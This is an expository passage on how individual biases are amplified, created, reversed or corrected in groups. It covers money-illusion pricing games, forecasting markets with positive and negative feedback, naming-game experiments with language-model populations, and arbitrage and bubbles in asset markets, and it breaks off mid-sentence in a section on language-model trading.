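The difference between the two cells in the top row, which measures individual bias, was small. But with human opponents and nominal payoffs, prices stayed too high for a long time. When the experimenters increased the money supply instead, prices adjusted with little delay. Players who were just slow at arithmetic should have been slow to adjust in both directions, whereas people who like large numbers have no reason to resist a rise.

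Petersen and Winn (2014), in a comment also titled *Does Money Illusion Matter?*, disputed the interpretation after running experiments based on the same design. They found no evidence that players preferred a high nominal payoff to a high real one. Players did use the nominal figures to choose among options with the highest real payoff, which simplified a difficult task. Petersen and Winn concluded that the difficulty explained most of the delay and money illusion only a little. In their reply of the same year, Fehr and Tyran argued that both sets of data show money illusion working through people's expectations, and pointed again to the difference between negative and positive shocks.

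That difference is hard to explain by difficulty alone. But the dispute is more about which bias starts the process than about what happens next. Petersen and Winn also found that how long prices stayed too high depended mainly on how players responded to one another.

In a game with one equilibrium, the error eventually fades. Fehr and Tyran also designed a pricing game with three equilibria, ranked by how much everybody earns in real terms. Money illusion could lead a group to settle on a worse one, and the loss was permanent, since no player can gain by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. Several equilibria are possible only if the best-response curve has a slope above 1 somewhere. There, the feedback gain is above 1, and a small push can move the group from one equilibrium to another.

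### The same game with substitutes

Switching a game from complements to substitutes usually changes other things too, such as the equilibrium and how much a mistake lowers a player's payoff. *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (Fehr and Tyran, 2007) held these fixed by using payoff tables that differed only in the sign of the slope of a player's best response to the others' prices. The experiment put 76 students in groups of four, ten groups with complements and nine with substitutes. All payoffs were nominal. After 15 periods the money supply was halved, which lowered the average equilibrium price from 25 to 12.5, and the groups played another 15 periods.

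| After the money supply was halved | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average price in the first period | 6.6 too high | 1.2 too low |
| Average expectation of others' prices in the first period | 8.0 too high | 0.9 too high |
| Choices exactly at equilibrium, first two periods | 23% | 67% |
| Players with rational expectations | 26% | 49% |
| Periods in which prices differed significantly from equilibrium | 8 | 0 |

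By the third period after the cut, 92% of players in the substitutes version chose exactly the equilibrium price. The complements version reached a similar level only in the last three periods.

In both versions, people mostly chose the best response to what they expected from others, so the results differed because their expectations did. Fehr and Tyran simulated groups that mixed *adaptive* players, who expect last period's average price to recur, with rational players, who correctly predict what the adaptive players will do. One adaptive player in four was enough to reproduce the results with substitutes. To match the results with complements, they had to start from the prices people chose in the first period and treat all four players as adaptive after that. The multiplier therefore can't be the whole explanation, because complements seem to have increased the number of biased players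 as well as the effect of each one.

Fehr and Tyran suggest that this happens because complements make the mistake cheaper. Suppose everyone expects the old price of 25 to continue when the new equilibrium is 12.5. With a slope of 0.9, the best response to 25 is

12.5 + 0.9 × 12.5 = 23.75

If everyone chooses this, their expectation is wrong by only 1.25. With a slope of −0.9, the best response is 1.25, so the expectation is wrong by 23.75. Nobody could overlook the second error, and it costs far more. In the actual game, if three of the four players were adaptive, one of them would have misjudged the others' average price by 2 with complements and by 17 with substitutes. The experiment can't show whether people corrected the larger error because it was easier to notice or because it cost them more.

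Other groups received payoff tables in real terms. With complements, their prices stayed significantly too high for four periods instead of eight, so money illusion accounts for about half of the delay. Fehr and Tyran attribute the rest to anchoring, or adjusting too little from a familiar starting point, here the old price.

Some of these groups played at the new equilibrium for at least ten periods and then received nominal tables, with no change in the money supply. Players began to expect the others to charge too much, by 4.6 with complements and 2.2 with substitutes. Those in the substitutes version responded by charging slightly less than the equilibrium price. Players with money illusion would have charged more, so many players in this version apparently expected others to have an illusion that they didn't have themselves. But each condition had only three or four groups, and the drop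 below equilibrium was not statistically significant.

Rules and payoffs alone don't determine the slope. In pilot sessions with a more conventional pricing game, players could all earn more by keeping prices high together, and they tried hard to do so. Many people will cooperate if others do, which adds a strategic complement that isn't in the payoff table. Fehr and Tyran designed the final game so that players could not earn more by cooperating in this way.

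### Forecasting a price that depends on the forecasts

If buyers expect houses to be worth more next year, they bid more now, and the price rises. Farmers who expect a high price for wheat plant more, which lowers the price. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues recreated both situations in the laboratory in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (2009). Groups of six people forecast a price for 50 periods. Each person saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but not the others' forecasts. The experiment had 78 participants in 13 markets, according to an earlier report on it, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004).

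In the market with positive feedback, which resembles housing or shares, the price was

(20/21) × (average forecast + 3)

plus a small random amount. In the market with negative feedback, which resembles wheat, it was

(20/21) × (123 − average forecast)

plus a similar random amount. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is about 60 in both. The slopes are 0.95 and −0.95.

If everybody is slightly optimistic and forecasts the last price plus 1, the price climbs to 80 with positive feedback, an error of 20. With negative feedback, it settles at 59.5, an error of half a unit.

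The payments also show how cheap a shared mistake can be. A forecaster earned

1300 − (1300/49) × error²

points per period, or nothing if this was negative. If everyone forecasts 70 in the positive-feedback market, the price is about 69.5 and they earn more than 99% of the maximum, although 70 is far from the equilibrium. In the negative-feedback market the price is about 50.5, and they earn nothing.

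Prices in the experiment were consistent with this. They typically came close to 60 within ten periods with negative feedback, but with positive feedback they swung widely around 60 or stayed above it. Some of the positive-feedback markets were still fluctuating at the end.

The formulas don't make this inevitable. If everyone always expected the last price to recur, the distance from 60 would shrink by about 5% per period in both markets, so 61% of it would remain after ten periods. But with negative feedback, the price would keep jumping from one side of 60 to the other, and people evidently noticed their errors and corrected them. With positive feedback, they learned to follow trends. On average they expected about two thirds of the latest price change to happen again, while forecasters in the negative-feedback market ignored trends. The kind of feedback changed how people formed expectations,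 as it did in the pricing game.

### Language models as forecasters

Language models tend to follow trends even when they forecast alone. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation and Miscalibration in LLM Stock Return Forecasts*, gave models the past returns of individual stocks, which tend to reverse. Like people, the models wrongly expected recent trends to continue, and changing the prompt did little to stop this. This is an individual bias, because the forecasts had no effect on the returns.

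The outcome in a market of forecasters also depends on the feedback. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) repeated the experiment by Heemeijer and colleagues with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two models that are now very old. Like people, both models followed trends with positive feedback but not with negative feedback. With negative feedback, GPT-4 took 10 to 15 periods to reach the equilibrium and GPT-3.5 took about 25. With positive feedback, GPT-3.5 produced large, slow swings, while GPT-4 quickly settled slightly above 60. GPT-4 didn't converge in either market when it had access to the reasoning behind only its latest forecast, instead of its last three or more.

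One of GPT-3.5's bubbles ended by accident. While prices were still rising, an agent wrote that it expected a further rise but gave a forecast lower than its previous one. The price stopped rising, and the other agents gradually lowered their forecasts too. Random variation in a model's answers can therefore start a reversal that none of the stated reasoning supports.

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in a market more prone to bubbles. The slope is again 20/21, but agents must forecast two periods ahead, so any agent that follows a trend has to extend it further. Agents know the dividend (3 per period) and the interest rate (5%), so they could calculate the fundamental value (3/0.05 = 60). No forecast can exceed 1,000. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. The results for people come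 from six markets in an earlier experiment.

| Six forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Periods from start to peak | Periods to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | | |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | | |
| Five Qwen3-14B and one GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Five Qwen3-14B and one Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 6.1 | 5.9 |

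Five of the 15 models produced bubbles when all six forecasters were copies of the same model. Another seven didn't, but most of their agents made biased forecasts. The remaining three (GPT-5 Mini and two Gemini models) stayed at or very close to 60. Bubbles seem to form only when the model can extrapolate a curve but doesn't work out the fundamental value. Qwen3-14B stopped producing them when its step-by-step reasoning was switched off, so more reasoning can make a market less stable.

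All three stable models showed some sign of familiarity with the original experiment or its result. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes cited the price equation, which it had not been given. Saxena and colleagues argue that this familiarity doesn't explain their main findings, since no model recalled the details or copied the human results. Still, it is hard to tell whether the three models stayed at 60 because they reason well or because they recognised the problem, so their stability may not mean that better models will calm markets.

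The stable models GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash also stopped forecasting the fundamental value of 60 when placed among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both started at that value but earned little, so they switched to following the trend. This was sensible, because the price rises when everyone else expects it to. Hedge funds that held technology stocks during the bubble were in much the same position.

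How the agents followed the trend affected both their earnings and the bubbles. Gemini-3-Flash tried to predict the other agents' forecasts and earned 536 points per period, while the Qwen agents around it averaged 388. Its markets had the sharpest bubbles in the table. GPT-5 Mini was more cautious and for a time blended the trend with the fundamental value. This slowed the bubbles, but GPT-5 Mini earned only 320 points, compared with 406 for the other agents in its markets. Developers who select or train agents for profit would therefore tend to favour the kind that makes bubbles sharper.

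Saxena and colleagues also ran 50 markets with six different models, only two of which produced bubbles on their own. About half of these markets had a bubble, and some formed after 25 calm periods. The formula for a stubborn minority helps explain how two agents out of six can cause a bubble. If the other four ignored them and forecast 60, the average forecast would be off by a third as much as the two agents' forecasts. If the other four instead predicted the resulting price correctly, the average would be off by 91% as much. The formula doesn't explain why identical line-ups produced a bubble in one run and not in the next. No other mixture gave such variable results, so it isn't clear how common they are.

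*When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025) puts models in a game of this kind about product adoption instead of forecasting. The product becomes more useful as more people adopt it, so adoption is a strategic complement. When asked how many others would join at each price, the models guessed too few at low prices and too many at high ones. The agents had no record of earlier rounds, so these errors were present before any feedback could multiply them, which makes them comparable to d in the formula.

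Competition between firms that set quantities offers a test of strategic substitutes, where mistakes should partly offset one another. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), a language model chose how much one of two firms produced. When the other firm was run by a program that always made the best response, prices came close to the equilibrium. When language models ran both firms, prices rose gradually and then levelled off above the equilibrium.

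A firm normally gains by producing more when the other produces less, so this looks like the tacit cooperation that Fehr and Tyran saw in their pilot sessions, where one firm's restraint encouraged the other's. The price could also have risen because both models produced too little by mistake, but its gradual rise fits cooperation better.

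## Shared conventions in populations of language models

Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. A convention like this is a pure case of strategic complements, because the only reason to choose an option is that others choose it. It also gives researchers a clear standard for bias, because an unbiased population should settle on each of two equally good options half the time.

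Researchers study shared conventions with the *naming game*. In the version for language models, a program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a word from the same short list without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then sees the other's word. An agent remembers its last five meetings and is instructed to score as many points as it can. The instructions don't mention a population, so the agents aren't told to agree on one word.

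*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested four models in this game, usually in populations of 24 copies of the same model. With ten letters to choose from, populations of all four models settled on a single letter. Three of the models took about 15 rounds, where a round is as many meetings as there are agents. Populations of 200 took a similar number of rounds.

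### From a chance match to a consensus

The researchers also ran the game with only two letters, Q and M. With an empty memory, the model Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is not significantly different from half. After one or two meetings, it usually repeated whatever its last partner had said:

| What the agent remembers | Repeats the last partner's word if it was M | Repeats it if it was Q |
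|---|---|---|
| One match | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| One mismatch | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| Two matches | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| A mismatch, then a match | 100% | 99.6% |
| A match, then a mismatch | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Two mismatches | 84.8% | 45.1% |

If two agents both say M at their first meeting, each will almost certainly say M again. If one of them then meets another agent that says M, it becomes even more likely to keep saying M. If it instead meets an agent that has just matched on Q, the two will probably swap letters. But the agent that said Q switches to M 93.6% of the time, while the agent that said M switches to Q only 84.1% of the time, so the average number of M speakers in the pair rises from 1 to 1.095.

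M therefore becomes slightly more common. As more agents say M, more meetings end in a match on M, and M takes up more of the agents' memories. Eventually every agent's memory contains only M, and they all keep saying it.

M won more often than the other letter. If the model treated the two letters alike, the columns of the table would be identical, and chance would decide which letter won. The other three models also had no significant preference between the letters when tested alone, but populations of them did.

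The test of single agents could have missed a preference of about one percentage point, which the game might then have amplified. This is unlikely to fully explain the result for Llama 3.1, whose preference changed as its memory filled up. Averaged over the likely memories, it chose M 48.7% of the time at the second meeting and 56.3% at the third.

### Amplification, creation and reversal

Flint and colleagues (the same three researchers and a fourth) then replaced the letters with eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning, such as "old" and "young". They used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, which is from the Qwen family.

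Running thousands of live agents would have cost too much, so they measured each model's behaviour once and simulated the rest. With two words and up to five remembered meetings, an agent can have

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

different memories. For each one, the researchers extracted the probability that the model would choose each word next. A simulated agent looks up its current memory and picks a word at random with those probabilities. In the three cases where Flint and colleagues compared simulated populations with live ones, the results were close.

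In populations of 24, they found three kinds of difference between agents and groups:

- **Amplification.** Llama agents preferred "Mexican" to "American" when alone, and populations of them did so more strongly.
- **Creation.** The agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but their populations favoured "African".
- **Reversal.** The agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but their populations settled on "gay".

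GPT-4o showed the same three patterns on these pairs. On other pairs, models that behaved almost identically alone settled on opposite options as groups, which testing single agents could not have predicted. For example, populations of Phi-4 and QwQ-32B settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

### Why large populations are predictable

With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs that "African" won depended heavily on the number of agents:

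| Agents | Runs won by "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The agents are the same in every row, and none has a preference when alone, but the aggregate bias grows from 10 percentage points to 50, the largest possible. The population size at which one word always won ranged from two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White".

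A simple model (not the researchers' own) shows why size matters. Suppose that whenever the number of agents using the favoured word changes, it is 10% more likely to rise by one than to fall by one. Starting from an even split among N agents, the favoured word wins with probability

1/(1 + 1.1^(−N/2))

This is 55% for four agents, 62% for ten and 99% for a hundred. A short run of luck can lead a small group to settle on the other word, but a large group would need a very long run.

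*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) calls these two situations *drift* and *selection*, terms borrowed from evolutionary biology. When GPT-4o agents had to choose between the names "dog" and "cat" for something, the winner varied from run to run in groups of eight, but "cat" won consistently in groups of 800.

In an infinitely large population, luck averages out completely. Flint and colleagues describe this case with a rate equation:

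dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i will have memory k after it meets an agent with memory j. The term −xₖ removes agents with memory k as they go into meetings, and the double sum adds the agents that come out of meetings with memory k. The same starting point always leads to the same result because nothing in the equation is random.

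A result's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points that lead to it. For GPT-4o, a consensus on "White" is stable, so a population that already used the word would keep it. But a population with empty memories starts in the basin of "African", and only a small population is likely to cross into the other basin by chance. For Llama, a consensus on "straight" is unstable, so a population that began with one would drift away from it.

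The word may then no longer count as a convention, since we usually think of conventions as things that could have turned out differently. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) uses variation between runs as one criterion for a norm, and concludes that whether a shared word qualifies can depend on population size.

### Why the classic game only amplifies

The naming game predates language models, and its original agents follow fixed rules. A speaker says a word it knows. If the listener also knows the word, both agents forget every other word. Otherwise, the listener learns it. Flint and colleagues gave these agents a bias by making any agent that knew both words say its favourite with a fixed probability, such as 60%.

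If that probability is 50%, the words are interchangeable, so each must win half the time and the group can't create a bias. If it is 60%, every choice is biased towards the favourite. A larger population makes the favourite more likely to win, but it can't reverse the bias because nothing pushes the group towards the other word.

A language model's bias, by contrast, can vary with its memory. These studies use "individual bias" to mean only the probability for an empty memory, which is one of 1,365, and the others need not lean in the same direction. Llama 3.1 had no significant preference between Q and M at first, but after two mismatches it was much more likely to return to M than to Q. Responses like this can create a bias and, if strong enough, overcome an initial preference for the other word, producing a reversal.

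Nobody has established why the models respond to their memories so unevenly. Flint and colleagues suggest that the training text, later training and the wording of the prompt all contribute, but they could not separate these causes.

### Realistic networks

The simulated populations were unrealistic because all the agents were copies of one model and any agent could meet any other. The models are also now several generations old. The words had no context, so an agent that says "gay" in this game isn't describing anybody, and the result doesn't show how a group of agents would treat people. When the researchers let agents add short reasons for their choices, groups still created biases and larger groups still had stronger ones, but it is unclear whether reversals also occur in that version.

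In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) put the same simulated agents into networks where most had only a few neighbours. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most often in every kind of network. The 42 combinations exclude two pairs on which Llama populations often failed to agree.

Both exceptions were GPT-4o pairs. When any agent could meet any other, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in all runs with more. When each agent had only four neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and 100% with 100,000. Larger populations made the outcome more certain in both networks, but which word won depended on the network.

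The network also affects how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn a convention. Passaro and colleagues added agents that always said the other word to a network where a few hubs had far more links than everyone else. Converting the population typically required 3% of agents to be stubborn if they occupied the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they had the fewest links.

Some networks prevent population-wide agreement. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 live Gemini 2.0 Flash agents in networks where each agent had three neighbours. Networks with tight local clusters tended to keep several competing letters. With a longer memory, agents in these networks settled sooner, but on separate local conventions rather than a shared one.

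### Populations of different models

Mixing different models is one possible remedy for a bias that copies of one model share. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested which model's choice prevails in mixed populations. They used seven model families, including recent ones like Claude 5. Each population had equal numbers of agents running a large, a medium and a small model from one family. They filled each agent's memory with a meaningless label assigned to its model, then let the agents talk until they agreed.

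In every model family, the strongest model's label won most often. When there were two models, the larger one won in 67% to 83% of runs. Minegishi and colleagues argue that larger models more consistently repeat the most common label in their memory, so they yield less to other models. Consistent agents gain influence whether or not they are right, as do people who resist revising their estimates.

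A mixed population may therefore adopt its strongest member's preference instead of an average of its members' preferences. In a mixture of three models of similar size from different families, the labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of runs, fairly close to equal. The labels had no meaning, so the experiment can't show whether real preferences would cancel in such a mixture, or whether newer models create and reverse biases as the older ones did.

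### Is the agreement really social?

Copies of one model may agree just because they make the same choice independently. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found this in a naming game with ten names. When every agent saw the names in the same order, they agreed largely because they preferred the same names. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long for seven of eight models, and the eighth no longer agreed reliably. Ashery's and Flint's teams randomised the order, so their results don't have this problem.

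Critics have also pointed out that the models' training data may include descriptions of earlier naming games, and that the models may be reproducing the known result. This could explain why populations reach a consensus at all, but it explains much less convincingly why Llama agents tend to choose one word when alone and the opposite word in a group.

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, offers a more general test, which so far covers opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 rather than words. It starts groups of the same model at different average opinions and compares where they end up:

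final average = (1 − κ) × starting average + κ × p

Here p is the answer the model gives alone. If κ is 0, the agents average one another's opinions. If κ is 1, they end up at p wherever they started, so the discussion contributes nothing.

Groups of Claude Opus 4.8 finished within about a point of their starting average on remote work, but near 2 on whether the Earth is flat, regardless of where they started. Results also differed between models. When asked what percentage of the Earth's surface is water, groups of Qwen 3.7 Max always converged on the correct 71, while groups of DeepSeek V4 Pro kept the average they were given, even if it was far off. An observer who saw only the final agreement could not tell whether a group's average had moved to that answer or started there.

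The formula doesn't account for reversals, which can occur in the naming game. In a reversal, the group can reach the same result from many starting points, even though the model would give a different answer alone. To detect a reversal, a tester has to vary the starting point and also question the agents individually.

Yang also measured each model's *coupling gain*, how far an agent's opinion moves when one neighbour's opinion moves by one point. The gain ranged from 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An impersonal number moved the agents about as much as a neighbour's opinion did, so coupling gain doesn't measure a specifically social influence.

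Coupling gain describes one agent facing one neighbour, so it isn't the feedback gain of a group, and it predicted group behaviour poorly. When six agents exchanged written arguments, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups came to agree, although these models had the lowest coupling gains, while DeepSeek groups stayed divided. An agent's response to written arguments from a whole group was a better predictor. Across 16 models, it correlated at −0.70 with how divided the groups remained.

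### Testing at more than one size

A developer who wants to find biases like these should test populations of several sizes. Larger populations take more computing per run but need fewer runs. Based on the GPT-4o figures for "African", detecting the bias reliably would take roughly 200 runs with three agents, about 40 runs with ten agents, and fewer than ten runs with a hundred.

Looking up probabilities in a table lets researchers simulate even huge populations with little computation, but only for very simple tasks. With ten words instead of two, an agent could have about ten billion different memories, and with free conversation the number is practically unlimited. For realistic tasks, developers will have to run live agents, connected as they will be in use, and check whether the results become more one-sided as the group grows.

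## Trading: when market prices correct biased traders

A financial market can pay people for disagreeing with the majority, whereas an agent that says the unpopular word in a naming game loses points, even if the popular word won because of a bias. If a share will pay out 100 and biased traders are selling it for 80, anyone who knows its value can buy it and make 25%. Their buying pushes the price up until it reaches 100 or they run out of money.

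*Arbitrage* is trading against a mispriced asset to profit when its price returns to fundamental value. Markets need it to remove systematic biases because these don't cancel when people's judgements are added up, as Camerer points out in *Do Markets Correct Biases in Probability Judgment?*.

Suppose each trader wants kᵢ shares for every unit by which their own valuation, vᵢ, exceeds the price, and sells on the same terms when it falls short. Purchases equal sales when the price is

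Σkᵢvᵢ / Σkᵢ

If eight traders value the share at 80, two value it at 100, and all have the same k, the price is the average, 84. If the two unbiased traders trade 20 times as aggressively as the others, the price is 96.7. A small minority can therefore correct most of the error, but only if it has a lot of money and is willing to risk it.

### When unbiased traders can only sell what they own

Traders can correct a price that is too low more easily than one that is too high. They need only cash to buy shares and push the price up, but to push it down they need shares to sell. Once they have sold all of theirs, they can continue only by *short selling*, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later. Many markets restrict short selling.

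Ganguly, Kagel and Moser (2000), in *Do Asset Market Prices Reflect Traders' Judgment Biases?*, tested the effect with base-rate neglect. After a signal of success, their asset was worth 234.5 to someone who reasoned correctly and 410 to someone who ignored the base rate. These values fit an asset that pays 500 after a success and 50 after a failure, where successes happen 15% of the time and the signal is right 80% of the time. The chance of success after a good signal is then

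(0.15 × 0.8)/(0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.41

so the asset is worth 50 + 0.41 × 450 = 234.5. A trader who forgets how rare successes are takes the chance to be 80% and gets 50 + 0.8 × 450 = 410.

Short selling was impossible in this market, so unbiased traders have no further influence once they have sold their shares, which they do at any price between the two values. The biased traders then bid against one another until the price approaches 410. If half the traders are biased, the average valuation is about 88 too high, but the price can end up 175.5 too high. The market amplifies the bias in this case because only the most optimistic traders still hold the asset.

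Now suppose the payments are reversed, with 500 for a failure and 50 for a success. After the same signal, the asset is worth 315.5, but the biased traders value it at only 140. The unbiased traders are now the buyers, and competition between them brings the price to about the right level.

In the experiment, when the problem came with a story, prices followed whichever group valued the asset most. Prices were strongly biased when the biased traders valued it most, and closer to the rational value when the unbiased traders did. When the same problem used balls and bingo cages instead, the bias was weaker and prices followed the highest valuations much less closely. Prices then came near the biased value only when most traders were biased.

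### How many unbiased traders it takes

Kluger and Wyatt (2004), in *Are Judgment Errors Reflected in Market Prices and Allocations?*, used the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens a losing door among the other two and lets the contestant switch to the remaining one. Switching wins two times in three, but most people think the two unopened doors are equally likely to hide the prize.

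When everyone in a group made this mistake, market prices were wrong too. Two unbiased traders out of six were enough to correct prices. It takes two because a single unbiased buyer can pay just over the biased price and keep the profit, while two have to outbid each other, which pushes the price up to the correct level. But only about a quarter of the groups had two unbiased members.

A larger market is more likely to contain a few unbiased traders. If 16% of people are unbiased, about 25% of groups of six will include at least two of them, compared with 85% of groups of 20. But those two may not have enough money to correct a market of 20. Larger markets can also offset biases that differ from person to person. In 2021, Sean Crockett and colleagues found that individual biases tended to cancel as markets grew.

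Competition can't correct prices when no trader has the right answer. Siddiqi (2009), in *Is the lure of choice reflected in market prices?*, ran a market based on a four-door version of the Monty Hall problem, which tests whether people overvalue the chance to make another choice later. When individuals had this bias, prices reflected it, and trading alone did not remove it.

Sometimes biased prices still contain accurate information. Forsythe et al. (1999) found wishful thinking in election betting markets and reproduced it in the laboratory. Traders overestimated the probability of the outcomes they wanted, yet relative prices were close to the predictions on average, which implies that all the prices were off by the same proportion. If claims on three candidates should cost 50, 30 and 20 but cost 55, 33 and 22, dividing each price by the total of 110 gives the right probabilities.

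### The risk that a wrong price gets worse

In these experiments, the asset soon paid out, which showed who had valued it correctly. A share has no set date when its value is revealed, so a trader who buys it below its value may have to sell it at an even lower price. In 1990, De Long and colleagues showed that this risk alone can keep a price wrong. They called it *noise-trader risk*, after traders who act on mistaken beliefs.

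The model has two assets that pay the same certain income, r, in every period. The first can always be exchanged for 1 unit of money, so the second ought to be worth 1 too. But the second asset's supply is fixed, and a fraction μ of traders are noise traders, who overestimate its next price by ρₜ. This error varies from period to period, with an average of ρ* and a standard deviation of σ. Everyone buys in one period and has to sell in the next.

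Traders buy more when they expect a larger gain and less when the next price is uncertain, depending on their dislike of risk, γ. Setting total demand equal to the fixed supply gives the price:

pₜ = 1 + μ(ρₜ − ρ*)/(1 + r) + μρ*/r − 2γμ²σ²/[r(1 + r)²]

For example, let r be 10%, μ 40%, γ 2 and σ 0.1. The noise traders usually overestimate the next price by 0.01, but today by 0.12.

| Part of the price | What it represents | Amount |
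|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fundamental value | 1.000 |
| μ(ρₜ − ρ*)/(1 + r) | Today's unusual optimism | +0.040 |
| μρ*/r | Usual optimism, now and in every later period | +0.040 |
| −2γμ²σ²/[r(1 + r)²] | Discount for the risk that the mood changes | −0.053 |
| **Price** | | **1.027** |

On an ordinary day the second term is zero and the price is 0.987. The asset is usually too cheap, even though the noise traders are optimistic on average. Their changing mood makes an otherwise safe asset risky, so all traders, including the unbiased ones, want a discount for holding it. The average aggregate bias therefore has the opposite sign to the average individual bias.

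The result depends on noise traders sharing a mood. If their errors were independent, a large market would average them out, σ would be close to zero and the discount would disappear. The result also depends on everyone having to sell after one period. Traders who could hold the asset forever would collect its income and ignore its price, and enough of them would keep the price at 1. Noise traders can also earn more than unbiased traders by holding more of the risky asset, which is one way biased traders survive.

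### Trading with other people's money

In 1997, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny gave a reason why a professional investor might have to sell early. People who specialise in finding mispriced assets mostly invest clients' money. The clients can't easily judge a strategy, so they judge the manager by recent returns and withdraw money after a loss.

In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the money a fund has in the second period is

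F₂ = F₁ − aD(1 − p₂/p₁)

where F₁ is the money it starts with, D is the amount invested in the mispriced asset, and p₁ and p₂ are the asset's prices. If a is 1, the fund loses only what the investment lost. If a is greater than 1, clients also take money out.

Suppose an asset is worth $100 and costs $80. A manager puts the fund's entire $10 million into it and gets 125,000 shares. The price then drops to $60, although the asset is still worth $100. The investment has lost $2.5 million, and with a = 1.6, clients withdraw another $1.5 million. The remaining $6 million is enough for only 100,000 shares, so the manager has to sell 25,000 even though the potential return has risen from 25% to 67%.

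A cautious manager would invest only half the money at first, buying 62,500 shares. After the fall, the fund would have $8 million, enough to own 133,000 shares in total. But a manager who holds back cash does less to correct the price when it is at 80. Either way, the mispricing persists, even though everyone in the profession may have noticed it. Clients have some reason to leave, because a loss could also mean that the manager was wrong about the value.

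### When informed traders join in

In the cases so far, unbiased traders have been too weak to correct the price. They can also have a reason to push it further from the correct value if they expect to resell at a higher price, as with the hedge funds that held technology stocks until shortly before the crash.

Suppose an asset worth 100 costs 140, and next month its price will either rise to 154 or collapse to 100. A buyer would gain 14 or lose 40, so an investor who doesn't mind risk should buy if the chance of a rise is above 40/54, or about 74%. This investor agrees with the sceptics that the asset is worth 100 and disagrees only about when the price will fall.

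The timing depends largely on other investors. In Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier's 2003 model, a bubble bursts only when enough informed traders sell. No trader can burst it alone, and none knows when the others noticed the bubble. A trader who sells early misses the gains, so each has a reason to hold the asset while the others hold it, which makes holding a strategic complement. Traders who all know that the price is too high can therefore keep it there for some time.

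### Bubbles in the laboratory

Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams published the standard laboratory experiment on bubbles in 1988. In a typical market, an asset lasted 15 periods and paid an average dividend of 24 cents in each. It was therefore worth 15 × $0.24 = $3.60 at the start and $3.36 after one dividend, falling to 24 cents before the last. Everyone knew the odds for the dividends, so nobody had better information.

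Even so, 14 of 22 markets had a bubble followed by a crash. Prices tended to rise after periods with more bids than offers and to fall when bids became scarce, which suggests that buyers were hoping to resell.

The hope of reselling at a higher price can't be the only cause of overpricing. In 2001, Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Charles Plott banned resale, and some people still paid more than the asset could be expected to return. At least some of the overpricing in these experiments was therefore error. Error and speculation can reinforce each other, because when confused people overpay, others can profit by buying first and reselling to them.

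Experience usually reduces bubbles. In Smith and colleagues' markets, it made them less likely but did not eliminate them. When the same people repeat the same market, the bubble has often gone by the third time. In 2005, Martin Dufwenberg, Tobias Lindqvist and Evan Moore mixed experienced traders with beginners in groups of six, and bubbles were small or absent, much as Kluger and Wyatt had found. But in 2008, Reshmaan Hussam, David Porter and Smith found that changing the dividends and the amount of cash could bring bubbles back among experienced traders. *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles* also concludes that bubbles can occur among experienced traders.

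Allowing short selling lowers prices, as the base-rate example suggests, but it doesn't necessarily make them accurate, because it gives pessimists more influence whether or not they are right. In Haruvy and Noussair's 2006 experiments, prices could fall below fundamental value when traders had plenty of capacity to sell short.

The size of price bubbles also depends on the trading rules. In a *double auction*, people buy and sell continuously at many different prices, while in a *call market* everyone submits orders and all trades happen at one price. *Trading Institutions in Experimental Asset Markets* (2024) reports significantly smaller bubbles under single-price rules. The paper attributes this to short-sighted traders with an upward bias, who have more effect on prices in a double auction because they can trade several times per period.

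### Markets of language-model traders

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, filled a call market with language-model agents. Each market had 20 copies of one of 14 models, and each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earned 5% interest per period. A share paid 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and after 20 periods the experimenters bought back every share for 14. Its value was therefore

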